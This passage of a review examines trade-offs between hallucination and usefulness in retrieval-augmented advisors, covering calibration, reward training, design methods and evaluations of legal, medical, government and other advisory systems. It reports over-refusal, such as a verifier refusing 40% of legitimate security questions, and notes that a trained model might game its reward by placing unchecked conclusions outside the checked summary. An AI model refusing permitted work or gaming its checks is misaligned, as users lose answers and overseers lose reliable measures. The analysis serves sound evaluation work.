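Everything left in a new answer then has support with probability at least 1 − α. With 99 calibration answers and α at 10%, q is the 90th score. If the required position is higher than n, no threshold gives the guarantee and the system must remove everything. A 10% limit therefore needs at least nine calibration answers, and a 1% limit at least 99.

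The guarantee holds only if the calibration questions and new questions are exchangeable, meaning they behave like random draws from the same pool, in any order. A calibration set from last year may not meet this condition if the benefit rules have changed or a different group of people has started using the advisor. The guarantee also depends on the labels. If the person or model labelling the calibration claims accepts conclusions with a missing premise, the filter will let similar conclusions through.

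It is also an average over all questions. Suppose 80% of questions need one source, and 5% of the answers to them contain an error. The other 20% need several sources, and 30% of the answers to those contain an error. The overall rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%, so the system meets a 10% limit despite the much higher error rate on questions that need several sources. A developer can calibrate separately for each group, but needs enough labelled answers in each and a way to tell which group a new question belongs to.

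The method pays for its guarantee in content. An empty answer contains no unsupported claims, so a system with poor scores can meet any limit by removing nearly everything. Conclusions that depend on several passages are at particular risk if the verifier is less sure of them. Suppose q is 0.85 and the carer's answer contains these claims:

| Claim | Score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| £15 of your pension contribution comes off | 0.96 | Yes |
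| You give enough care | 0.95 | Yes |
| Your remaining earnings are under the limit | 0.83 | No |
| You qualify | 0.78 | No |

All four claims are supported, but the filter has removed the answer to the carer's question. More accurate scores would help more than a different limit. If the verifier scored joint conclusions accurately, the filter could provide the same guarantee while removing fewer supported claims.

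### Why settings need testing together

A better search may make no difference if a later stage still rejects the answer. Krishnan (2025), in *Beyond Component Strength*, tested three improvements to a system in which separate models searched, answered and verified. The basic system refused ten of 25 legitimate queries, or 40%. All ten were questions about security, such as what a prompt injection attack is, that resembled attacks themselves. The improvements were:

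- A web search when the local documents matched poorly. Refusals stayed at 40%, although the system searched the web for 40% of queries.
- Confidence thresholds that varied with the difficulty of the query. Refusals again stayed at 40%.
- Two verifiers instead of one. Refusals appeared to fall to 0%, while hallucinations appeared to rise from 0% to 40%.

The third result came from a change of label. The system again answered the ten security questions by saying that it did not have enough information. The single verifier had labeled this reply a refusal, while the pair labeled it an unsupported answer.

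Krishnan reports that refusals fell to 2% with all three improvements combined and concludes that they work only together. The evidence for this is weak. The test had 50 queries, including 25 attacks that the system was supposed to refuse, so 2% is a single refusal. The same row of results lists a 40% hallucination rate, or 20 queries. If those were refusals mislabeled as hallucinations, the combined system refused about 42% of queries. Krishnan also states that the system correctly refused 34% of the attacks, which is impossible if it refused only one query.

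The variable thresholds are questionable too. They required confidence above 0.50 for simple queries but only 0.35 for difficult ones, which allows more doubtful answers where errors are most likely. This makes sense only if refusing a difficult query does more harm than refusing a simple one.

With so few queries, the single-change results are still only a useful warning. A developer who tested web search alone might have discarded it because of refusals that the verifier could have caused. Reading the ten replies would have shown that the second verifier had changed nothing for the user.

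### A tuning procedure

A developer can choose among all these settings with one labelled test set and an explicit cost for each kind of error.

1. **Build the test set.** Collect real questions and sort them by how many sources they need: none available, one, or several. For each answerable question, record the passages and points that a good answer requires. Copies of the questions with one needed passage removed test whether the advisor notices the gap. Keep part of the set aside for a final check.
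2. **Check the search first.** Measure how often every needed passage reaches the model. If source B rarely arrives, no verifier threshold will give the carer a supported answer.
3. **Sweep the settings.** Vary the number of passages, the relevance cut-off, the prompt, the verifier's threshold and the treatment of failed claims. Test the promising changes in combination as well as singly. The verifier should read all the passages together, and people should check a sample of its decisions and of the refusals.
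4. **Put a cost on each error.** Someone who knows the users should decide how many needless refusals are as bad as one wrong answer. Incomplete answers need a cost too, or the sweep will favour settings that delete too much.
5. **Choose the cheapest setting for the questions users actually ask.** Confirm the result on the questions kept aside.

The invented results below show how the last two steps work. Each group contains 100 questions. Errors are wrong or unsupported answers, and only needless refusals are counted as refusals.

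| Setting | No source: errors | One source: errors / refusals | Several sources: errors / refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5 | 2 / 8 | 4 / 45 |
| Medium | 12 | 3 / 3 | 7 / 18 |
| Loose | 40 | 6 / 1 | 15 / 5 |

Suppose an error is four times as bad as a needless refusal. Over the whole test set, the strict setting produces 11 errors and 53 refusals, for a total penalty of 4 × 11 + 53 = 97. The penalty is 109 for the medium setting and 250 for the loose one, so strict looks best.

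But the test set gives each group equal weight. If 10% of real questions have no source, 50% need one and 40% need several, the combined penalty for errors and needless refusals per 100 real questions is 34.4 for strict, 30.7 for medium and 54.5 for loose. Medium is now the best choice, because the strict setting refuses almost half of the questions that need several sources, and these are much more common than questions with no source. Strict becomes the better choice only when an error is more than about 5.5 times as bad as a needless refusal.

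Small test sets limit how finely a developer can tune. Four errors in 100 questions are compatible with a true error rate from about 1% to 10%, so the difference between four errors and seven could easily be chance. If two settings are that close, the developer needs to test more questions of the same kind before choosing between them. The developer also needs to rerun the test set after switching to a new model, making a large change to the documents or adopting a different version of a vendor's check, because any of these can change every score.

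## Training and design that aim to improve both

A stricter prompt or a different threshold usually reduces one kind of error by allowing more of another. *Guaranteeing Knowledge Integration with Joint Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this tradeoff on 500 questions by varying the weight GPT-4o's answers gave to retrieved documents relative to its memory. Raising the documents' weight from 0.2 to 1.0 increased factual accuracy from 67.1% to 81.5% but lowered coherence from 92.3% to 66.3%. At every weight, roughly two-thirds of answers had a serious fault, such as omitting a key fact or contradicting a document.

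Choosing a weight selects a point on one system's trade-off between hallucination and usefulness. Retraining the model or changing how it builds an answer might reduce hallucinations without making it less useful. Only a study that measures both can show this, because a system that says less will usually hallucinate less. The evidence is stronger if the improvement holds on questions that need several sources, and if the study uses a different measure of success from the one used in training, because a model can learn to exploit flaws in the measure it is trained on.

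### Rewarding supported answers

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026) used this method to train a medical advisor built on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model from 2024. The advisor searches clinical guidelines, a database of medical facts and research abstracts, then writes a summary of the evidence with citations, followed by an answer.

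The researchers first trained the model on worked examples from larger models, then compared two rewards. One depended only on whether the answer was correct. The other, a gated reward, gave credit for a correct answer only if the cited passages supported every claim in the summary.

| Training | Correct answers | Fabrication rate | Evidence score | Correct with irrelevant passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
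| Worked examples only | 69.6% | 16.5% | 65.1 | 61.3% |
| Then rewarded for correct answers | 74.6% | 31.8% | 58.7 | 69.4% |
| Then given the gated reward | 75.1% | 4.7% | 82.6 | 58.5% |

The fabrication rate is the share of claims in the summary that have no citation or cite only passages that don't support them, so it includes true claims without a citation. The evidence score, from 0 to 100, measures how well the summary matches the claims that physicians thought it should contain.

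Rewarding a model only for correct answers improved its answers but made its justifications worse. Once the model can recall an answer, checking its reasons earns no extra reward. In one case, it recommended a suitable drug for a man with diabetes and a previous heart attack, but wrote from memory that a trial had found 38% fewer major cardiovascular events. The trial had found 14% fewer of these events and 38% fewer cardiovascular deaths.

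The gated reward is:

reward = correct × gate + 0.2 × search relevance + 0.5 × faithfulness − 0.1 × share of search budget used

The "Correct" term is 1 or 0. An entailment model estimates the probability that each cited passage supports a claim, and the highest probability is the claim's score. If every claim scores above 0.7, the gate is 1 and faithfulness is the average of the claims' scores. Otherwise, the gate is 0 and faithfulness is −0.5.

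Suppose all of the advisor's searches find relevant text and it uses two of its eight permitted searches. The rewards are then:

| Answer | With the gate | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with claims averaging 0.9 | 1.625 | 1.625 |
| Wrong, with claims averaging 0.9 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Correct, with one unsupported claim | −0.075 | 0.925 |

Without the gate, a correct answer with a bad justification still scores higher than a wrong answer with a good one. Removing the gate but keeping the other terms raised the fabrication rate from 4.7% to 12.8%.

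The entailment model is an imperfect substitute for a human reader, catching about 84% of unsupported claims in a test on 200 labelled examples. Chen and colleagues used a different model, GPT-5.5, to judge the final results, and physicians who checked 300 claims confirmed the large gap between the two rewards. However, GPT-5.5 applied the same rule as the reward, checking a claim against one cited passage at a time. The evidence score is more independent because it relies on the physicians' lists.

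The single-passage check also penalises synthesis. If an advisor trained this way wrote "You qualify" in its evidence summary and cited A, B and C, the summary would fail the check, and the correct answer would earn no credit. The model might learn to state such conclusions only in its final answer, which the check does not cover.

The judge, GPT-5.5, was also stricter than physicians about claims that had to be inferred from the cited passage. One borderline claim said that a patient with a kidney-function reading of 72 needed no dose adjustment, citing a passage that advised against the drug for readings below 30. Physicians accepted 82% of claims like this, and GPT-5.5 accepted 68%. In a check of 50 responses, 78% drew on several passages, but the check did not establish whether any single claim needed several passages together to support it.

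The gated reward did not make the advisor less useful when its search worked. The advisor trained with it was as accurate as the version rewarded only for correct answers, scored higher for safety on open-ended consultations (64.5 compared with 51.3), and scored about the same for comprehensiveness. But when the researchers replaced the retrieved passages with irrelevant ones, the gated version's accuracy fell by almost 17 points, while the other version's fell by five. Like a strict prompt, the gate seems to have made the model rely less on its memory.

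Developers who use this kind of training still have to balance faithfulness against usefulness. Doubling the weight on faithfulness raised the evidence score to 86.2 but lowered accuracy to 74.1% and produced more hedging.

The method worked about as well on a 14-billion-parameter model, cutting fabrication from 30.5% to 4.3%. GPT-4o, with the same search tools and no special training, answered 84.3% of questions correctly and had a fabrication rate of 8.8%. A small model with this training can therefore cite more reliably than a larger one and still give more wrong answers. The study did not train any model larger than 14 billion parameters, so it is unknown how much the gate would help today's strongest models.

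### Using attention as a warning signal

Jia, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards*, take the reward signal from inside the model instead of comparing claims with passages. Their system gives one language model three sets of small trainable additions, for planning the query, selecting passages and writing the answer. A separate small network, the critic, reads the strength of signals from selected attention heads and estimates the risk of hallucination, from 0 to 1. The reward is:

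reward = F1 − 0.08 × risk

F1 here measures word overlap with a reference answer. The researchers trained the critic on true and false answers to general questions, without retrieved passages, so it detects signs that an answer is false, not signs that it lacks support from the passages. Given one true and one false answer, it assigns the higher risk to the false one about 76% of the time.

With Qwen3-8B, 21.2% of the system's answers on RAGTruth contained unsupported claims, compared with 32.0% for the strongest competing system, which was similar but trained on F1 alone. With two Llama models, the reductions were 5.6 and 3.3 percentage points. A separate language model judged these answers, so the hallucination result doesn't depend on the critic's scores. Qwen's F1, the measure of usefulness, rose slightly from 46.3 to 47.9, but F1 was also part of the training reward.

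The critic's contribution is less clear. Jia and colleagues report how removing it affected answer scores, but not how it affected hallucination. Without the critic, F1 on RAGTruth was 44.4. When they kept the critic but shuffled its risk scores among the answers, F1 was 46.2, so about half of the improvement in F1 appeared even when the penalties were unrelated to the answers. But shuffling lowered recall from 48.1 to 38.2, which suggests that the real scores carry some useful information.

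The system's accuracy was also 2.2 and 2.8 percentage points higher than the competing system's on two sets of multi-step questions. The study did not measure hallucination on those questions, so some of the additional correct answers could have unsupported reasoning.

The reward can also discourage justified refusals. In one example, the model was asked why a Russian grand duke's wife had died, and none of the selected passages gave a cause. It answered "not mentioned", which was faithful to the passages. This counted as incorrect because the reference answer was "stroke", and the critic added a penalty for high risk. A developer who wants strict grounding would need to reward such replies when the context is insufficient.

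### Training an advertising help system

*MedAgent-R1* changed the reward but not the search. *Towards Faithful Industrial RAG* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) changed both in a system that answers advertisers' questions for the Chinese technology company Tencent. Alongside ordinary search, the system runs an added graph search, which follows recorded links between products, rules and procedures. The graph search covers only the 10% of material that past queries retrieved most often, because searching the whole collection this way would be slow.

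They then trained Qwen3-32B with a reward that combines four scores:

reward = comparison with a reference answer + style + 2 × safety + 2 × valid links

For the first score, a judge model compares how well the new answer and a reference answer fit the source material, but it does not check every claim. A link counts as valid if it appears in the retrieved text, or if it works and begins with an approved address, so a working link to the wrong page could pass.

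Li and colleagues tested the search and the training separately and together. Human experts rated completeness from 0 to 10 and recorded whether each answer contained any unsupported content.

| Model and search | Completeness | Answers with hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on examples, ordinary search | 6.43 | 1.17% |
| Trained on examples, graph search | 6.91 | 0.47% |
| Trained with the reward, ordinary search | 6.46 | 0.17% |
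| Trained with the reward, graph search | 6.99 | 0.13% |

Graph search accounted for almost all of the gain in completeness, while the reward reduced hallucination under both kinds of search. Together they improved both measures, which is better evidence of an improved trade-off than a fall in hallucination alone. But the hallucination rates are low. Of the 3,000 test answers, 0.47% is about 14 and 0.13% is about four. Li and colleagues designed the graph search for questions that need linked evidence, but they did not report results by the number of sources a question needed.

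The trained model also improved on FaithEval, whose faulty documents were not used in the reward. Compared with the original Qwen3-32B, its accuracy rose from 63.8% to 84.6% on contradictory documents and from 44.6% to 53.4% on unanswerable questions, so it still answered many questions that it should have declined.

In a two-week test on live users, the share of answers that users liked rose from 0.21% to 0.27%, and the share they disliked fell from 0.26% to 0.14%. The new system was compared with a different model that used ordinary search, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the training. Another live test, reported as evidence for the graph search, found the same rise in likes and a fall in dislikes to 0.18%. Better search may therefore explain much of the improvement in ratings. Very few users rated answers, and those who did may not be typical.

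### Drafting from memory and documents separately

GuarantRAG, the system that Zhao and colleagues built, assumes that a model's memory is better for organising an explanation and documents are better for facts. It writes a draft from each and combines them:

1. A small model decides whether the question needs documents. If it doesn't, the main model answers from memory.
2. If it does, the main model drafts an answer from memory, and a specially trained copy drafts another from the documents. The training uses direct preference optimisation, as Trust-Align does. It treats the document's content as the preferred response and the memory draft as the rejected one, even when the memory draft is correct.
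3. Another model splits the document draft into segments of one fact each. As the main model writes the final answer, the system repeatedly finds the segment most similar to the current sentence and uses it to influence the next word.

The last step changes the model's hidden state, the list of numbers from which it calculates the probability of each possible next word:

new state = h + γ × e(s)

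Here h is the ordinary hidden state, e(s) is a list of numbers representing the chosen segment, and γ sets how strongly e(s) influences the model. This influence makes some words more likely without forcing the model to use them. Despite the paper's title, it does not guarantee that a fact will appear correctly in the answer.

Joining the drafts is especially difficult when the conclusion depends on the facts. Suppose the memory draft uses an old earnings limit of £190, so its verdict is that the carer's £195 is too much. Correcting the limit to £200 also requires reversing the verdict. In Zhao and colleagues' check of 300 memory drafts for multi-step questions, human reviewers found the structure of the reasoning valid in 89.4%. But this check came before the joining step, so it doesn't show whether the conclusions still followed after the facts changed.

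Overall, with Qwen3-14B, 13.2% of GuarantRAG's claims were hallucinated, compared with 30.4% for ordinary retrieval and 20.4% for the best rival. Human annotators checked the claims against the documents, so this measure was separate from the training objective. GuarantRAG's usefulness score, an average of five measures of similarity to reference answers, was 75.8, compared with 62.8 for ordinary retrieval. None of the five directly measures completeness or whether readers found the answer helpful.

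Answers to HotpotQA's multi-step questions also improved, although the size of the gain is uncertain. In the main results, exact matches with the reference answer rose from 30.6% to 43.9%, but in a separate test with the same model and question set, they rose from 34.5% to 40.7%. In that separate test, the special training alone added 3.7 points and the joining method alone added 2.6. Zhao and colleagues give hallucination rates only as averages over five question sets, so the effect on hallucination for multi-step questions alone is unknown.

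One of the study's successful examples of GuarantRAG's answers includes outside knowledge. The source reports trial results for the diabetes drug metformin, and the answer adds that the benefits probably come partly from anti-inflammatory effects. The source does not mention these effects, so the addition is a hallucination under the study's definition. GuarantRAG's design is a form of permissive grounding, and a developer who needs every claim to come from the documents would have to check the final answer.

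The full method also requires access to the model's hidden states, which companies that sell closed models don't provide. For those models, Zhao and colleagues approximate the joining step with prompts and a second model that chooses between candidate passages. This version is slower and performs worse.

### Building text from tracked claims

Instead of joining two finished drafts, a system can assemble its text from claims whose sources it already knows. Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, does this for summaries of several news articles:

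1. **Extract.** A language model lists each article's claims and copies the quotation behind each one. Software finds the quotation in the article and discards the claim if it can't.
2. **Group.** The system groups claims from different articles if they have the same meaning, which it checks by testing whether each entails the other. It also marks contradictions.
3. **Select.** It chooses groups that are important, well supported and not repetitive.
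4. **Write.** A language model turns the chosen groups into prose and ends every sentence with the labels of the groups it used.
5. **Check.** A verifier compares each sentence with its quotations. The system tries up to two repairs and deletes sentences that still fail.

The labels link to stored quotations, so every sentence in the summary has a traceable source. Guan distinguishes this traceability from faithfulness. The software can guarantee that a quotation exists, but the model may have misread it, grouped it with a different claim or added something while writing the summary.

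Grouping matching claims is most useful when several articles report the same fact. Guan tested how many of the articles supporting a fact each system found (recall) and how many of its citations were right (precision). The closest rival selects passages before writing but doesn't group claims.

| System | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Closest rival | 38% | 61% |
| Control that always cites two articles | 57% | 55% |
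| Tracked claims | 64% | 75% |
| Tracked claims without grouping | 31% | 62% |

The control shows that citing more articles isn't enough to match the full system. But finding the same fact in several articles is different from drawing a conclusion that needs all of them. Sources A, B and C contain different rules, so grouping would leave them separate. The writing step could cite all three in one sentence, but the study did not test whether it draws correct conclusions from several sources combined.

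The system also gives a claim more weight when more documents contain it, so five copies of an outdated page could give the £190 earnings limit too much weight. The system offers some protection against this by marking contradictions and reporting both sides. On a set of news stories with conflicting reports, it showed 61% of the conflicts, compared with 22% for the closest competing system.

Guan tested most directly whether the trade-off had shifted. Varying the tracked-claim system's selection threshold produced a curve of faithfulness against coverage, or how much of the important content a summary includes. Varying the rival systems' settings produced curves for them too. At a coverage of 0.68, the highest that either rival reached, the tracked-claim system led the closer one by about 0.10 on a faithfulness scale from 0 to 1. The lead narrowed to 0.07 at coverage below 0.5. By contrast,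 checking and filtering an ordinary language model's summaries mostly traded coverage for accuracy, raising the factual score from 0.75 to 0.79 but cutting coverage from 0.66 to 0.49.

Most of the lead over the closest rival depends on the final check. Without it, the faithfulness score falls from 0.91 to 0.86 and citation precision falls from 84% to 77%, close to the rival's 0.85 and 76%. Running the same check on the rival's output raised its precision by only one point and sharply reduced its coverage. Tracking claims seems to make a failed sentence easier to repair, because the system can search its stored groups for a better source.

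The training and test measures partly overlap, because the system uses entailment models to select and check claims, and Guan scored the results with a different entailment model trained on some of the same data. The human study is more independent. Annotators found full support for 89% of the system's claims and took an average of 9 seconds to check each one. The figures were 82% and 14 seconds for the closest rival, and 68% and 31 seconds for an ordinary model that cited whole passages.

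These figures measure ease of checking, and Guan does not claim that the summaries read better. The method costs about eight times as much as an ordinary summary and takes 75 seconds instead of 10. A reader makes up the extra 65 seconds by checking three claims, since each check is 22 seconds faster than with the ordinary model. A public-service chatbot whose users rarely open a source would benefit much less.

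### A reward that permits joint conclusions

None of these studies tests whether its method preserves correct conclusions that need several passages together. A developer could adapt the gated reward to do this by replacing its single-passage test with the joint test, applied to all the passages a claim cites and the user's own facts. "You qualify", with citations to A, B and C, could then earn full credit. To stop a model from citing every passage it finds, the reward could also test whether the claim still passes when one citation is removed. If "You qualify" passes without source B, either the citation is unnecessary or the verifier is supplying the missing information from its own knowledge.

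Training would also need to include versions of each question with a necessary passage removed, and to reward a partial answer or a refusal on those versions. The verifier is still the weak point because if it accepts incomplete evidence, as many verifiers do, the advisor will learn to guess the missing rule and cite the other two.

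## Evidence from legal, medical, public-service and technical advisors

The training and design studies mostly used question sets with known answers. Advisors for lawyers, taxpayers and engineers must also handle overruled cases, missing conditions and scattered records, and a wrong answer or a refusal affects each group differently. In evaluations in these fields, one tool refused often and was still unreliable when it did answer, but some changes reduced hallucination and made answers more useful.

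### Commercial legal research tools

By 2024, legal publishers were promoting retrieval as a cure for hallucination. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three of their products that spring: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. The researchers, most of them at Stanford University, put 202 questions to each tool and to GPT-4 without search. They registered the questions in advance, so they could not pick ones that the tools got wrong, and graded the answers by hand with three labels:

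- **Accurate**: the answer is correct and cites law that supports it.
- **Incomplete**: the tool refuses, misses the question, or gives a correct answer without citations.
- **Hallucinated**: the answer contains a false statement or cites a source that does not support it.

A correct, properly cited answer counted as accurate even if it addressed only part of the question, so "incomplete" does not mean that an answer left out some points. An answer that faithfully repeated an overruled case counted as hallucinated.

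| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 350 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 17% | 175 |

All three legal research tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4. Practical Law gave many incomplete answers, but the rest were not more reliable as a result. It hallucinated on about the same share of questions as Lexis and gave far fewer usable answers. Excluding incomplete answers, about 46% of Practical Law's answers were hallucinated, compared with 21% of Lexis's.

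Magesh and colleagues attribute Practical Law's low response rate to its document collection, which contains only articles by the publisher's own lawyers. The other two tools also search cases and statutes. The first version of the study compared only Lexis and Practical Law. LawNext's *Stanford will augment its study finding that AI legal research tools hallucinate* (2024) reports that critics objected that these were different kinds of product. Thomson Reuters had refused the researchers access to the Westlaw tool three times, but provided it after they published the first results. Westlaw, which searches a fuller collection, gave far fewer incomplete answers than Practical Law, but a third of its answers were hallucinated.

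Westlaw's answers were longer, so each had more chances to contain an error. If Lexis's answers had been as long, with errors independent and equally common per word, about 31% of Lexis's accurate or hallucinated answers would have contained an error, instead of 21%. Westlaw's figure was 44%, so length explains only part of the difference.

Lexis and Westlaw also tended to hallucinate for different reasons. Poor search contributed to 47% of Lexis's hallucinated answers and 20% of Westlaw's, while reasoning errors contributed to 28% of Lexis's and 61% of Westlaw's. Westlaw often found relevant cases but misread them, for example by presenting a defendant's statement as the court's view.

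Some errors would pass a check against a single passage. Lexis answered a user's question by citing a case as support for the claim that a new Missouri law made it an offence to camp on state land without permission. The case's description of the law supports that claim, but the Missouri Supreme Court struck the law down in the same case.

Magesh and colleagues chose difficult questions, so their percentages do not estimate how often the tools failed in everyday work. The products have also changed since 2024.

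A later test found much less refusal and fairly high accuracy. In Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), ChatGPT and three specialist legal products answered about 200 questions on US law, and lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing which product had written them. Accuracy scores ranged from 78% to 81%, and no product reported missing sources on more than eight questions. The questions and scoring differ from the Stanford study's, so the results do not measure progress since 2024. Vals AI has a customer relationship with at least one of the vendors, and vendors could withdraw their products before publication, which may have removed weaker results.

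ChatGPT behaved like a permissively grounded advisor. When it could not find a judgment or law, it reported this and then answered from its own knowledge, which earned it partial credit. The specialist products scored six points higher on the quality of their sources. Scores were 14 points lower on average for questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, but there were only 14 such questions, and ChatGPT's scores did not fall.

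### Few errors per claim, many per answer

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) analysed eight research systems, each pairing keyword or embedding search with one of four language models. The systems answered questions in English about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and questions in French about a national civil code. The table shows results for four of the systems on the 149 GDPR questions.

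| System | Claims per answer | Hallucinated claims | Answers with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search, GPT-5 | 17.9 | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| Embedding search, GPT-4 | 6.9 | 3.0% | 20.1% |
| Embedding search, GPT-5 | 9.5 | 5.6% | 36.2% |
| Embedding search, Llama 3.1 8B | 9.2 | 9.5% | 48.3% |

The best system's two error rates are consistent because its answers are long. If errors occurred independently, about 24% of its answers would contain at least one error, close to the 20.1% observed.

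The GPT-5 and GPT-4 systems each gave 149 answers, 119 of them without a hallucination. In the other 30, the GPT-5 system made 51 unsupported claims and the GPT-4 system made 33. But the GPT-5 system also made about 2.6 times as many supported claims overall. A lawyer who checked every claim would find an unsupported one about once in every 52 claims with GPT-5 and once in every 31 with GPT-4. Someone who checks nothing is equally likely to get an answer containing an unsupported claim from either system. Das and colleagues did not measure completeness, so GPT-5's extra claims could be important legal conditions or padding.

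On the French questions, the best system's rates were even lower, at 1.2% of claims and 8.3% of answers. These figures need some caution because the study also reports a stricter rate, counting only contradicted claims, of 6.1% for this system. That rate cannot be higher than the 1.2% for all hallucinated claims if both are measured the same way, so the study presumably checked claims against different evidence for each.

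The main test had too few questions with false premises to reveal that the keyword and GPT-5 system was prone to hallucinating on them. One such question asks how the GDPR requires organisations to submit their assessments to a public registry, although the GDPR has no such requirement. The system made no unsupported claims on the 13 questions of this kind in the main test. A legal expert then wrote new questions, and the system hallucinated on 8 of the 26 GDPR questions with false premises (31%), compared with 16% of the expert's general GDPR questions.

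Magesh and colleagues, by contrast, found that legal tools did best on questions with false premises. This is partly because, for these questions only, their scoring accepted a refusal that mentioned finding no relevant sources. Practical Law refused most of these questions.

Refusing to answer protects the user from an invented registry rule, but correcting the mistake is more useful. A strictly grounded advisor may not be able to correct it, because a few passages that don't mention a registry don't prove that the GDPR never requires one. The advisor would need a passage that rules the requirement out, or the full text of the regulation.

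### Medical advice

In medicine, Chen and colleagues rewarded their advisor for supported claims, which reduced fabrication without making open-ended advice noticeably less comprehensive. Accuracy fell sharply, however, when the retrieved passages were irrelevant. The advisor is a research prototype, so its results do not show how well products used by clinicians perform.

In medicine, omitting information can do as much harm as inventing it. An advisor could get a perfect faithfulness score even if it recommends a drug without mentioning that its sources warn against giving it to patients with poor kidney function.

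### GOV.UK Chat

The British government's chatbot became available to all users of the GOV.UK app in May 2026, as Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026) announced. More than 10,000 people had already tried it in two public pilots. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%. An answer counts as accurate only if it meets every standard for published guidance, and inaccurate answers often address only part of the question.

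The chatbot answers 88% of questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy figure applies only to the questions it answers, about 79% of in-scope questions get an accurate answer, 9% get a wrong or incomplete one, and 12% get none. The Government Digital Service doesn't report a separate hallucination rate, so the 9% could be mostly incomplete answers or include many false statements.

The government's helplines receive more than 100,000 calls a day, according to the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group's article *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). If the chatbot took on half of these, or 50,000, as the government hopes, and all were within its scope, then at its current rates of error and non-response it would give about 4,400 wrong or incomplete answers a day and leave 6,000 questions unanswered.

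The developers intended each change to improve at least one of their six quality measures without harming the others, according to the Government Digital Service. For instance, the chatbot had failed to answer some questions in the web pilot because of how users phrased them, so the team let it ask for clarification. This can reduce refusals without letting the model use outside knowledge. The size of the effect is unclear because the team hasn't published the earlier answer rate.

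The more powerful models were more accurate but slower, and an answer took 10.7 seconds on average. In a test, users were more satisfied when answers arrived faster.

Higher accuracy has not clearly made users happier. In the app pilot, 73% of survey respondents found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied with it. Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) gives figures of nearly 70% and just under 65% for the first trial. But the pilot survey appears to have had only 45 responses, so the true share of users who found the chatbot useful could be from about 59% to 84%.

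In May 2026, LITRG asked the chatbot a small set of common tax questions and judged it less accurate than the official 90%. Three of the answers show how much can depend on a missing condition:

- **Bank interest.** Someone with £5,000 of interest asked whether they needed to file a tax return. The chatbot correctly explained that this was below the £10,000 threshold for savings income and that other factors could still require a return.
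- **Winter fuel payment.** Someone with a £33,000 pension asked whether they had to give the payment back. The chatbot began with a plain "no", but the £35,000 limit applies to total income, which the user hadn't given. It mentioned checking total income only later in the answer.
- **A gifted house.** The chatbot told a user that giving a house to a sister would not lead to capital gains tax. It left out the rule that treats such a gift as a sale at market value, which can make tax due.

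A stricter ban on outside knowledge might not have prevented the last two errors, because the pension answer needed another fact from the user and the house answer needed another rule. LITRG warns that taxpayers remain responsible for complying with the rules even if the chatbot misleads them.

### Finding a food pantry

Better search can make an advisor more useful while also reducing hallucination. Hasan, Cure and Sarkar (2026), in *TRACE*, built an advisor for a directory of about 800 food pantries in Kansas and tested it with 16 language models on 1,000 artificial queries. The basic version searched the directory as ordinary text. The best version chose candidate pantries by using recorded links between each pantry and its location and opening hours, then checked the candidates' text for conditions such as whether visitors need identification.

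| Average over 16 models | Text search | Search using location and hours |
|---|---|---|
| Needed pantries among the top three results | 40% | 91% |
| Responses that meet every condition in the query | 64% | 88% |
| Responses naming a pantry outside the directory | 10.5% | 2.1% |

Every model improved on the last two measures. But the test favours the new search, because Hasan and colleagues produced the reference answers by filtering the directory in much the same way. Their definition of hallucination is also narrow. It doesn't count a response that names a real pantry but gives the wrong opening hours, although that error could send someone on a wasted trip.

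Hasan and colleagues conclude that better search makes the choice of model matter less, but their results support this mainly for hallucination, where the gap between the best and worst models shrank from 12.7 percentage points to 4.8. The gap in meeting the user's conditions barely changed, from 21 points to 20, so weak models were still worse at using the information even when the search found the right pantries.

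### Advising international students

A student planning to study abroad may need to combine visa rules, entry requirements, costs and deadlines. Daitx and Amar (2025), in *Domain-Grounded Evaluation of LLMs in International Student Knowledge*, compared 14 model configurations on questions from ApplyBoard, the student-advising company where they work. Faithfulness scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.84. Scores for answer relevancy, which measures how directly an answer addresses the question, true or not, varied much less, from 0.64 to 0.75.

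GPT-OSS 20B, a small open-weight OpenAI model, tied for the highest relevancy and had the lowest faithfulness. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest faithfulness but below-average relevancy. Across all 14 models, the two scores have a correlation of about −0.5, which looks like a trade-off. Without GPT-OSS 20B, the correlation weakens to about −0.3.

Whether a thinking mode appears to increase or reduce hallucination depends on the measure used. Daitx and Amar tested five models with and without thinking. Thinking lowered the faithfulness score of four models and left the fifth unchanged. They attribute the drop to models adding requirements that were not in the references. But on ANAH v2, which checks answers piece by piece, four of the five models had fewer unsupported or contradicted pieces with thinking on, and none had more. Daitx and Amar do not report the number of questions, so small differences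 could be due to chance. Their results offer little support for a general rule that more reasoning makes an advisor less faithful.

### Changing the model at a scientific facility

At the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray research facility in Illinois, staff may have to piece together a fault's history from a logbook, a maintenance request and a wiki. *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (2026) describes an advisor that searches these records together. Sainju, Jarosz and colleagues tested it on 50 questions written by a language model from the facility's records, including one whose answer was not in them. Another model judged the answers. The researchers measured completeness as the share of vital facts that an answer stated in full.

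The researchers then tried ten models for writing the answer while keeping the search the same. Completeness ranged from 58.1% to 70.3%, but the share of hallucinated claims varied more, from 5.6% to 30.6%.

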